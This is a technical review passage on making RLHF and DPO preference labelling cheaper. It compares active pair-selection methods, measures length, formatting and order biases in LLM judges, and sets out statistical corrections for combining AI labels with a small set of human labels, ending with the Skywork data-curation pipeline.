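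Suppose six of the ten members rank response A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. Double Thompson sampling then compares A with B about 71% of the time. It never selects a response D that no member ranks first, even if the members disagree about how bad D is. In that case, the variance rule might use many labels on D.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the results of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth of the labels. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. The best method without an ensemble, which favoured responses with high predicted scores, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. As in the later study, a reward model simulated the annotators.

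Asghari and colleagues went back to the variance rule in 2026, possibly because their policy was learning, so bad responses became rarer and the rule wasted fewer labels on them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also trained the policy online and found that the variance rule produced a better model than double Thompson sampling. They got a better model still by combining the two, picking the first response by Thompson sampling and the second to maximize the ensemble's disagreement about the pair.

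Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend double Thompson sampling when the labels come from a product's users, because the two responses it selects are both likely to be good. Paid annotators can be shown a bad response if the comparison is informative.

### How much comes from exploration

Online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training on 200,000. At \$0.50 a label, the labels would cost less than \$10,000 instead of \$100,000. Online training reached that win rate before periodic training would have refreshed its responses for the first time.

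This tenfold saving comes from both online updating and exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method and conclude that both parts bring large gains, but they give a figure only for the full algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues' method needed two to five times fewer labels than online training on random pairs, which gives a rough guide to the split. If exploration saved as much in the Gemma experiment, online updating would account for the remaining factor of two to five.

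Fresh responses don't account for all of that remaining factor. The online method also trained the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, used extra prompts and added the nudge, while the offline method trained it on random pairs without the nudge. Asghari and colleagues tuned each method separately, so these features may not have helped offline training. But testing these features one at a time would show how much a team could gain without changing how it collects labels.

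### The projected 1,000-fold saving

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected with their algorithm would match a billion collected offline. This is an extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels. They fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, with separate values of $a$ and $b$, and extended both curves. The exponent $b$ sets how fast the win rate approaches 100%.

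The projection depends heavily on the ratio of the two exponents. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent for exploration must be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The experiment measured the tenfold saving with a simulated annotator, but the projected 1,000-fold saving is too uncertain to use in a budget.

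### Active selection for DPO

Separate work adds active selection to DPO, where the policy itself implies a reward for each response. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) label the pairs whose implied rewards differ most. They also test choosing prompts with high *entropy*, for which the model's answers vary most.

The model is already confident about pairs with large differences. The argument for choosing them is that DPO learns most from a pair when the model is confidently wrong. As with a reward model, the size of the update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the label. If the model predicts 0.95 for one response, the factor is 0.05 when the annotator agrees and 0.95 when the annotator disagrees.

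But a model whose predictions are well calibrated is wrong on only 5% of such pairs. The average factor is then $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95\approx0.10$, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model rates as even. If the model's predictions are right only half the time, as they might be before it has learned anything, the average is 0.5 however large the difference in implied reward. So this factor can help the rule on average only if the model is wrong more often than right. Any early benefit probably arises because responses with very different implied rewards also tend to differ more in content.

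The rule helped in the original experiments, which used two models of about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as the annotator. On film reviews, 256 chosen labels gave a win rate of 82%, against 76% for random ones, and 512 chosen labels did almost as well as 768 random ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, 512 chosen labels gave a win rate of 60%, against 56% for random ones. Selecting by entropy alone was barely better than random choice. Later comparisons with this rule need some care, because *CoAct* (2026) describes it as choosing the pairs with the smallest difference, which is the reverse of the original rule.

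In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) use a measure of uncertainty closer to optimal design. They replace the feature difference $z$ with the gradient of the difference in implied reward, and pick pairs whose gradients point in directions that earlier labels have not covered. To keep this manageable, they compute the gradient only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same size, which would otherwise depend on response length.

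In each round of the ActiveDPO experiments, the researchers generated 3,000 pairs and labelled 50 of them using a reward model trained on human preferences. Across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random selection, the rule from Muldrew and colleagues, and a third active method. On one task with the largest model, the methods performed about equally. The researchers note that selection tends to matter less for larger models.

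Their results also support the concern about large differences. On Llama 2 7B, the Muldrew rule did well in the first round but poorly in later ones, and did worse overall than random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that as the model learns, it becomes usually right about the pairs with the largest differences, so labels on them add little.

### Random pairs against chosen pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (April 2026), tests this kind of rule on newer models. The rule selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The baseline picks random pairs from the same online policy. The experiments use four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, judged by three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate.

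| Task | Random pairs higher | Chosen pairs higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 6 | 3 |

Many of the differences are within the noise of three training runs. But random pairs did better than actively selected ones in all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models, sometimes by a lot. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, judged by GPT-5 mini, the win rates were 85% for random pairs and 66% for selected ones. The paper concludes that active selection brings little benefit, but with the strongest judges it made the results worse.

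One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

The paper finds one possible use for the rule, which is when training is unstable. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness using a safety reward model, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. These figures are consistent with one of three runs losing almost 30 points while the other two barely changed. Pairs chosen by the rule caused no such loss. But when Llama 3.2 3B was trained on general instructions, chosen pairs led to a similar collapse and random pairs did not, so the rule does not reliably prevent these losses.

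These collapses also show that a weak judge's win rate can be meaningless. In one run with Gemma 2B, the model gave an empty answer to all 16 sampled prompts by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because their baselines differ. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against offline training, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares two online methods. Its negative result therefore applies only to the gain from choosing which pairs to label, not to the benefit of online updating. The gain from choosing pairs is perhaps a factor of two to five.

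How each method measures uncertainty probably explains most of the rest. The Muldrew rule uses the difference in implied reward, which is a sign of confidence when it is large, while the ensemble method uses disagreement within the ensemble, which is a sign of missing data. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both in the same system, on summaries, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The Muldrew rule saved many labels on the smallest model and almost none on the largest. The ensemble method beat random pairs at all three sizes. When GPT-4o mini replaced the reward model as judge, the Muldrew rule led at first but random pairs overtook it, much as in the GPT-5 experiments.

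In contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much in pretraining that any varied sample of their responses is good enough. The Liu experiments cannot rule this out, because they used Pythia, an older family of models. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is a closer test, because it used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method has an ensemble of 20 and buys a label only for prompts where the members disagree about the best response. For the other prompts, it trains the policy on the ensemble's prediction.

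Across three runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, AERO used 81,800 labels, while online DPO on random pairs used 192,000 and reached lower win rates. In a control experiment, the researchers collected labels for the same share of prompts but chose the prompts at random. The average win rate was lower at every label count, so the ensemble's disagreement helps identify where labels are useful. All the labels came from a reward model whose preferences are always consistent, which makes the task easier than learning from human labels.

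A separate reward model also helps, partly because it can supply extra training pairs without human labelling. In the experiments of Liu, Chen and colleagues, choosing pairs with the ensemble improved the policy, and training the policy on pairs labelled by the ensemble improved it further. Their saving therefore comes from both better comparisons and more training data. A separate reward model is not essential, however, since ActiveDPO does not use one and still beat random selection.

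Model size alone is a weak explanation. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that gained from exploration is larger than any model in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, an outside test with an AI judge, when trained with AERO, compared with 40.5% when trained on random pairs. AERO also used less than half as many labels. These results come from a single run of each method. None of these studies trained a model larger than 9 billion parameters, so the gain could still shrink at the size of commercial models.

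The evidence favours choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees over choosing pairs at random, and random choice over choosing the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. But all of these experiments simulated the annotators while the policy was training. Real annotators are less consistent, and they may also find it hard to judge the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees.

### Computing time and annotators' time

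The extra computation is cheap compared with human labels. In the three AERO runs, it came to about 93 GPU-hours, or roughly \$280 at an assumed \$3 an hour. The 110,200 labels saved would have cost \$55,100 at \$0.50 each. Larger models need more computation, but a method that reliably saves labels can be much slower than random selection and still save money. The 20-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* is a problem mainly because the rule saved no labels.

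Scheduling people is harder. Updating after every 64 labels means about 310 updates for 20,000 labels. If 64 annotators work at once and each label takes three minutes, the labelling takes about 16 hours, but the annotators are idle during every update and the GPUs are idle during every batch. Few vendors are set up to work this way.

A team with an ordinary contract can still get part of the benefit. If it receives 4,000 labels a week, it can update the policy after each delivery and use the new version to generate the next week's responses. This is periodic training, with updates about six times as frequent as in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues. The team can also use an ensemble to choose the pairs for each delivery.

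## Adding AI labels and correcting their bias

A language model can also label comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume that each AI label costs \$0.05, so a team with 500 human labels could add 20,000 AI labels for \$1,000. But AI labels contain systematic errors, which do not average out as the number of labels grows. If people and the AI both label a small set of the same comparisons, the team can measure those errors and correct for them.

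### AI labels on their own

Training on AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. An early version was Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. People labelled comparisons for helpfulness only, and a language model guided by written principles judged harmlessness. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google used no human feedback and reached near-human performance on summarisation, according to Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*.

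Saito and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4's error rate was 33 percentage points higher when people had preferred the shorter answer than when they had preferred the longer one. This does not prove that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did, because people also tended to choose longer answers. If people and GPT-4 had each independently picked the longer answer 65% of the time, GPT-4 would have been wrong on 65% of the comparisons where people chose the shorter answer and 35% of those where they chose the longer one, a gap of 30 points.

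*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a cleaner test with pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the answers had the same content, but only one used markdown formatting. The table shows how often each model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus how often it chose the other.

| Model | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
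|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 padded pairs, the two small negative values may be due to chance. The preference for formatting is larger, and people mostly don't share it. In a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

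The order of the responses can matter as well as their length. In Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four LLM judges compared summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% once all the summaries had to meet a length limit. With length controlled and no ties allowed, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

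Order effects are easier to deal with than a preference for length or formatting. Randomising the order of the responses turns order effects into random noise, which makes each label less informative but doesn't bias the labels towards any kind of response. A preference for length or formatting remains in either order, and the policy will learn it.

### Correcting a proportion

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. The AI picks the longer one in 60% of 20,000 comparisons. People and the AI both label another 500 comparisons, chosen at random. On these 500, the AI picks the longer response 61% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time. The AI's rate is 10 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is $60\%-10\%=50\%$.

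This is a *prediction-powered estimate*. With $N$ comparisons that only the AI has labelled, $n$ that people have labelled too, human labels $y$ and AI labels $\hat y$ (each 0 or 1), it is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat y_j-y_j).$$

The estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the AI is, because the AI's expected average is the same in both random samples and cancels out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that survey statistics has long used the same construction.

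Its precision depends mainly on how often the AI and people disagree. In the simplest case, people and the AI each pick the longer response half the time and disagree on 20% of comparisons. An AI label then has a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The error $\hat y-y$ is $+1$ on 10% of comparisons, $-1$ on another 10% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up:

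$$\frac{0.25}{20{,}000}+\frac{0.20}{500}=0.0004125.$$

An estimate from $M$ human labels alone has a variance of $0.25/M$, which matches the variance of the combined estimate when $M\approx606$. The 20,000 AI labels therefore reduce the variance by only as much as about 106 more human labels would.

Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 500 comparisons used to measure the error. At 75% agreement, the variance of the error is 0.25, the same as for a human label, so the AI labels don't help. Below 75%, the correction adds more noise than the AI labels remove.

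### The best weight and the ceiling

The team can do better by giving the AI labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_n+\lambda\,(\bar{\hat y}_N-\bar{\hat y}_n),$$

where a bar denotes an average and the subscript shows which sample it covers. A weight of 1 gives the first estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI labels. The term in brackets compares the AI's average on the large sample with its average on the human-labelled one. If it is positive, the 500 comparisons probably happened to contain too few in which people prefer the longer response, so the estimate should go up.

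Let $\rho$ be the correlation between human and AI labels. On balanced data with symmetric errors, $\rho=2q-1$, where $q$ is the rate of agreement, and the best weight is $\rho N/(N+n)$. At 80% agreement this is about 0.59. The human labels are then worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

labels. As $N$ grows, this approaches $n/(1-\rho^2)$, so the AI labels can multiply the value of the human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The table shows what 500 human labels are worth when the team adds AI labels.

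| Agreement | $\rho$ | 20,000 AI labels, weight 1 | 20,000 AI labels, best weight | Unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 332 | 535 | 536 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 488 | 661 | 667 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 606 | 771 | 781 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1,176 | 1,331 | 1,389 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2,222 | 2,384 | 2,632 |

The first two rows use the rates at which unguided AI labels matched the verified human labels in the Skywork data, 63% on subjective comparisons and 75% on objective ones. At those rates, AI labels help less on subjective comparisons, where the team most needs human labelers.

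Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, no method has lower variance in large samples than the weighted estimate. They also compare it with an older correction from medical testing, which estimates how often the AI is right for each human answer and solves for the true proportion. At 80% agreement, the older correction with 500 human labels is only as precise as about 270 human labels alone, so the team would do better to ignore the AI labels.

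Buying AI labels saves money if the human labels would have to come from experts, but not if a cheap crowd could provide them. Labelling all 20,500 comparisons with the AI costs \$1,025. At 80% agreement, and with the best weight, this replaces about 270 human labels, which would cost \$5,400 from experts at \$20 each or \$135 from a crowd at \$0.50 each.

Disagreement between annotators also limits the saving, because an AI cannot predict their random mistakes. If annotators pick the better response 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's may have done, even an AI that always picks the better response can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most about 1.9.

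### From a proportion to a training loss

The loss for a reward model or a DPO policy is an average over comparisons, so the same correction applies. The team takes the average loss on the AI labels, and subtracts the amount by which AI labels change the loss on the human-labelled comparisons:

$$L=L_{\text{AI}}^{(N)}-\Big(L_{\text{AI}}^{(n)}-L_{\text{human}}^{(n)}\Big).$$

If the person and the AI agree on a comparison, its two losses cancel. If they disagree, the logistic loss has a convenient property. Let $t$ be the score difference in favour of the response the person chose. The correction for that comparison is then

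$$-\log\sigma(t)+\log\sigma(-t)=-t,$$

so it pushes the score difference towards the human choice with the same force however large $t$ already is.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, describe the correction as a change of labels. Their method, DeDPO, also includes the AI labels for the human-labelled comparisons in the first average. Suppose people have labelled 1,250 of 5,000 comparisons. The other 3,750 keep their AI labels. A human-labelled comparison gets the target

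$$\hat y+\frac{5{,}000}{1{,}250}\,(y-\hat y).$$

If the AI's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the target is 4. The extra weight makes up for about three similar mistakes the AI has presumably made on comparisons nobody checked.

An ordinary label is never above 1. With a target of 4, the loss on a comparison has no minimum and keeps falling as the score difference grows, so a large network can reduce the total loss by memorising the disagreements instead of learning what they have in common. Pham and colleagues lower the target to 2 by using equal numbers of human-labelled and AI-labelled comparisons in each batch. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, so they still need a KL penalty or early stopping.

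### Human labels from another source

Teams often want to reuse human labels from an existing dataset whose responses came from a different model. The AI may make different mistakes on those responses. Xia and colleagues handle this in *debiased DPO* (DB-DPO) by weighting each human-labelled comparison by

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

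where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled set and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ the one that wrote those in the human-labelled set. A pair that is twice as likely in the AI-labelled set counts double. The probabilities are usually unknown, so the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and derive the weights from its predictions.

Their bound on the policy's shortfall in reward includes a term that depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that term the same size, as it does when estimating a proportion with a weight of 1.

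The paper's second method, *debiased identity preference optimisation* (DIPO), does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, minus a KL penalty. This probability is a proportion, so DIPO uses the prediction-powered estimate directly. At each step the policy and the reference model write new responses, the AI compares them, and human-labelled comparisons are used to correct the AI's bias. As the policy changes, it becomes less likely to write the responses in these human-labelled comparisons, so they need new weights. In the experiments, these weights are clipped to between 0.8 and 1.25, which keeps training stable but lets the correction adjust only slightly to changes in the policy.

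### Tests of debiased DPO and DIPO

Xia and colleagues tested both methods with AI labels that they deliberately biased towards the first response listed, longer summaries, or responses the AI itself was likely to write. No people labelled comparisons for the experiment. The target labels, which made up 20% of the total, came from a reward model in the film review task and from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the other two tasks. The biased labels matched the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. The win rates in the table come from the same source as the target labels.

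| Task | Method | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DPO | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Film reviews | IPO | 70.2% | 73.5% | 89.5% |
| Summaries | DPO | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | IPO | 65.6% | 69.8% | 78.3% |
| Dialogue | DPO | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | IPO | 58.8% | 60.6% | 63.6% |

The correction helped every time, although the dialogue gains are small compared with each figure's 1.9-point margin of error. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the target labels, did much better than DIPO, scoring 86.8% on film reviews and 75.8% on summaries. Part of its gain may come from weaker regularisation, because the extra term effectively halves the KL penalty.

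For summaries, the researchers also varied the share of target labels in a pool of 14,764 prompts. Debiased DPO scored 73.4% with 10% target labels (about 1,500), while uncorrected DPO scored 72.5% with 30% (about 4,400). The correction therefore reduced the number of target labels needed by about two-thirds compared with mixing the two kinds of labels uncorrected.

But a team could also discard the AI labels, and the main tables don't report results for training on the target labels alone. That comparison matters because the AI labels were so poor. When estimating a proportion, using 2,950 target labels (20% of the pool) to correct AI labels with 63% agreement would be about as precise as using 1,700 target labels alone. Debiased DPO gives the AI labels full weight, so it may have done worse than DPO trained only on the target labels.

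### Tests with image models

Pham and colleagues include this baseline and use labels from real people. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' choices. They used human labels for 1,250 pairs and labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, for the other 3,750. The model's labels matched people's about 83% of the time. The table shows the average PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human preferences, over 15 random seeds.

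| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, no correction | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding the AI labels without correcting their bias made almost no difference, while DeDPO matched the result of using four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, where the AI agreed with people 93% of the time, the correction made less difference because there was less bias to remove.

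About 20 people then compared the resulting images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to uncorrected mixing 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time, so DeDPO fell slightly short of full human labelling.

A fourfold saving is more than we would expect from the AI labels. With equal halves in each batch, DeDPO gives the AI labels a weight of 0.5, which is almost exactly the best weight for estimating a proportion when AI and human labels agree 83% of the time. The 1,250 human labels would then be as useful as about 1,860. The extra human labels probably added little in this experiment, since people preferred the model trained on all 5,000 to the one trained on mixed labels only 56.3% of the time. If a model trained on 5,000 human labels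 is only slightly better than one trained on 1,250, a modest improvement from the AI labels can close most of the gap.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the AI labels with random ones. DeDPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 21.65, compared with 21.56 for mixing the labels without correction and 21.76 for using the 1,250 human labels alone. The correction removes bias on average but cannot remove the noise that useless labels add.

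### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that insisting on zero bias wastes good AI labels. Their method combines three average gradients at each training step: $g_h$ from the human labels, $g_a$ from the AI labels on the same comparisons, and $G_a$ from the AI labels on the other comparisons. The combined gradient is

$$\hat g=g_a+a\,(g_h-g_a)+b\,(G_a-g_a).$$

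With $a=1$, the estimate is unbiased, and $b$ is the weight on the AI labels. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, training uses only the AI labels. In between, the bias is $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the bias of the AI labels' gradient.

Let $V$ be the lowest variance that any unbiased choice can reach with unlimited AI labels. The best value of $a$ and the resulting mean squared error are

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V},\qquad \text{error}=aV.$$

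Suppose $B^2=0.01$ and $V=0.04$. Then $a=0.2$ and the error is 0.008, compared with 0.04 for the best unbiased correction and 0.01 for the AI labels alone. With 100 times as many human labels, $V$ falls to 0.0004, $a$ rises to 0.96, and the error is almost the same as that of the unbiased correction. The trade is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce and the AI is fairly accurate. ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training, using estimates from each batch.

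The variance $V$ is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from human labels alone, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the human and AI gradients. This gives the same ceiling as for a proportion, but the correlation can be much lower. If the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, the correlation is zero at the true weights, because the model leaves only the annotator's random choice unexplained, and an AI cannot predict that from the text. An unbiased correction would then save no labels in large samples, even with an excellent AI, which is a strong argument for allowing some bias. The unbiased correction can still help earlier in training, or if the AI picks up something that the reward model's features miss.

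In the main reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues trained only the head of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 78,000 Skywork comparisons. They treated the dataset's labels as human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the comparisons. For the rest, they simulated AI labels by flipping a share of the original labels at random. With about 780 human labels and 20% of the AI labels flipped, ABC-Align was 77% accurate, compared with 70% for the unbiased method PP-SSL and 64% for training on human labels alone. With 5% flipped, ABC-Align needed less than a tenth as many human labels as training on human labels alone.

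Random flips are an easy test because they do not favour any kind of response. The experiments therefore also used labels from real reward models, with human labels for about 3,900 comparisons (5%).

| Source of AI labels | Agreement | Human labels only | Simple mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
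| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained head | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in every row. In the last row, the untrained head's labels agree with people no more often than chance, yet adding them raised ABC-Align's accuracy by 5 points. Because these labels provide almost no information about preferences, the gain probably comes from another effect of the training procedure, such as regularisation. The same effect could account for about half of the 10-point gain with Llama's labels. PP-SSL gained nothing from the untrained head's labels and 6 points from Llama's, as expected.

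ABC-Align also did best when the researchers trained all of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, again with randomly flipped labels. It reached 72% accuracy with human labels for 5% of the comparisons, while human labels alone reached 68% with 30% labeled. These "human" labels were UltraFeedback's own, most of which came from GPT-4. On school mathematics, where a program can check the answers, ABC-Align beat PP-SSL by 1.5 to 2 points. ABC-Align therefore looks promising for a team with a few hundred or a few thousand human labels, but nobody has yet tested it with new labels from people and a commercial AI judge.

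### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that people labelled a random sample. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons are subjective, and on those the AI overestimates how often people prefer the longer response by 10 percentage points. If it makes no average error on the rest, its overall bias is 2.5 points. If people label only subjective comparisons, the team will subtract 10 points and end up with an estimate 7.5 points too low, which is worse than no correction.

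Active learning and systems that send only difficult pairs to people both produce samples like this. If every comparison had a known, nonzero chance of going to people, a team can correct for the selection by weighting each human label by one over that chance. Weighting can't correct for a rule that always sends certain kinds of pair to the AI, because people never label those pairs. The simplest solution is to reserve part of the human budget for randomly chosen comparisons.

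A random sample can also be too small. At 80% agreement, the measured bias has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.20/n}$, or 6.3 points for 50 human labels. If the AI's true bias is 3 points, correcting it with so few labels usually makes the estimate worse. With a weight of 1, the correction starts to improve the estimate at about 220 labels. Detecting different biases for recipes, legal questions and code requires a sample of that size for each.

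The human labels used for the correction must also be ones the AI judge wasn't trained on. If a team fine-tunes its judge on 500 human labels and then measures its error on the same 500, the error will look close to zero and the correction will do almost nothing. Pham and colleagues saw a sign of this when the image model supplied its own AI labels during training. DeDPO raised the PickScore by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when Qwen2.5-VL supplied the labels. Using separate human labels to train the judge and to correct it avoids the problem.

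The correction moves the AI labels towards the reference labels, including any mistakes in them. In the summary experiment of Xia and colleagues, DIPO raised the win rate by 4.3 points when judged by Claude Haiku 5.5, which supplied the target labels. When judged by GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, the win rate fell by 0.6 points, a change within the margin of error. If annotators prefer fluent wrong answers to terse right ones, the corrected labels will also favour the wrong answers. Because the reference sample is small, a team can often afford careful experts for it. At \$20 a label, 500 expert labels cost \$10,000, and the AI labels are then corrected towards the experts' judgement instead of the crowd's.

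## Dividing the comparisons between people and AI

A random sample of human labels is enough to correct the AI's bias. A team can also use *routing*, which means sending people the comparisons that the AI is most likely to get wrong and keeping the AI's labels for the rest. Suppose an AI labels 12,000 comparisons and gets 2,000 wrong. A good routing rule sends 2,000 comparisons to experts, including 1,700 of the ones the AI got wrong. The other 300 errors stay among the 10,000 comparisons that no person sees. At \$20 for an expert label and \$0.05 for an AI label, the total cost is \$40,600, compared with \$240,000 for having experts label everything.

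Nobody knows in advance which AI labels are wrong, so a routing rule has to use indirect signs, such as a mismatch between the AI's label and a reward model's prediction.

### The Skywork pipeline

Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. The comparisons already had labels, but their quality varied widely, so the task was to find and fix the bad ones.

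The first stage covered up to a million comparisons in eight rounds. Language models described each comparison, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what a good answer needed. People then verified a small set of labels, called *gold*, and language models labelled a larger set, called *silver*. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

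The test results determined which comparisons to label next. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had preferred. If $p$ was 0.5 or less, the pipeline retrieved the eight most similar comparisons from the unverified pool. Otherwise it retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four for $p=0.6$ and one for $p=0.95$. Several language models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with up to eight similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples. The pipeline combined their answers across models and repeated runs.

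The AI therefore labeled the comparisons that resembled the reward model's mistakes, and people gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones. Most routing rules do the reverse. This division makes some sense here because the pipeline uses each gold label several times, to test reward models and to guide the AI, and a doubtful label would do harm each time.

The second stage covered tens of millions of comparisons without any human labelling. The researchers trained a *gold reward model* on the human-verified labels alone. One filter kept a comparison if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. About 5 million comparisons passed this filter and needed no new labels. The whole pipeline kept 26 million comparisons. Fewer than 500,000 had full human verification, equal to at most 2% of the number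 kept.

### What the human labels added

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial set brought almost no improvement. By contrast, 290,000 curated comparisons were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also ran the first stage without human guidance, using only language models and a reward model to filter the data. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds. For the last column, the researchers added the rejected comparisons back with their labels reversed.

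| Curation | Kept comparisons | With reversed labels added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| AI only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| AI with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points with the kept comparisons and 8.5 points with the reversed ones included. Reversing labels hardly helped without human guidance, probably because the AI could not identify which labels were backwards.

A check on random samples from the second stage supports this explanation. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the full filter, but with only 60% of those made by two older reward models together. They agreed with 88% of those made by the gold reward model alone, so most of the improvement came from this model, which was trained only on human-verified labels.

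Human examples also made the AI's labels more accurate. The labels matched the verified ones on 93% of objective comparisons and 84% of subjective ones when the AI had human guidance and retrieved examples, up from 75% and 63% without guidance. Under the $(2q-1)^2$ rule, the signal in each label roughly triples on objective comparisons, to 0.74, and rises more than sixfold on subjective ones, to 0.46. The test comparisons came from the same gold set as the examples, so near-duplicates may have inflated these figures.

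In a separate test of the first round, plain AI curation raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold examples to the AI's prompt raised the score by another 0.9 points. AI labels with examples gave about two-fifths of the benefit of human labels, at a tenth of the price per label.

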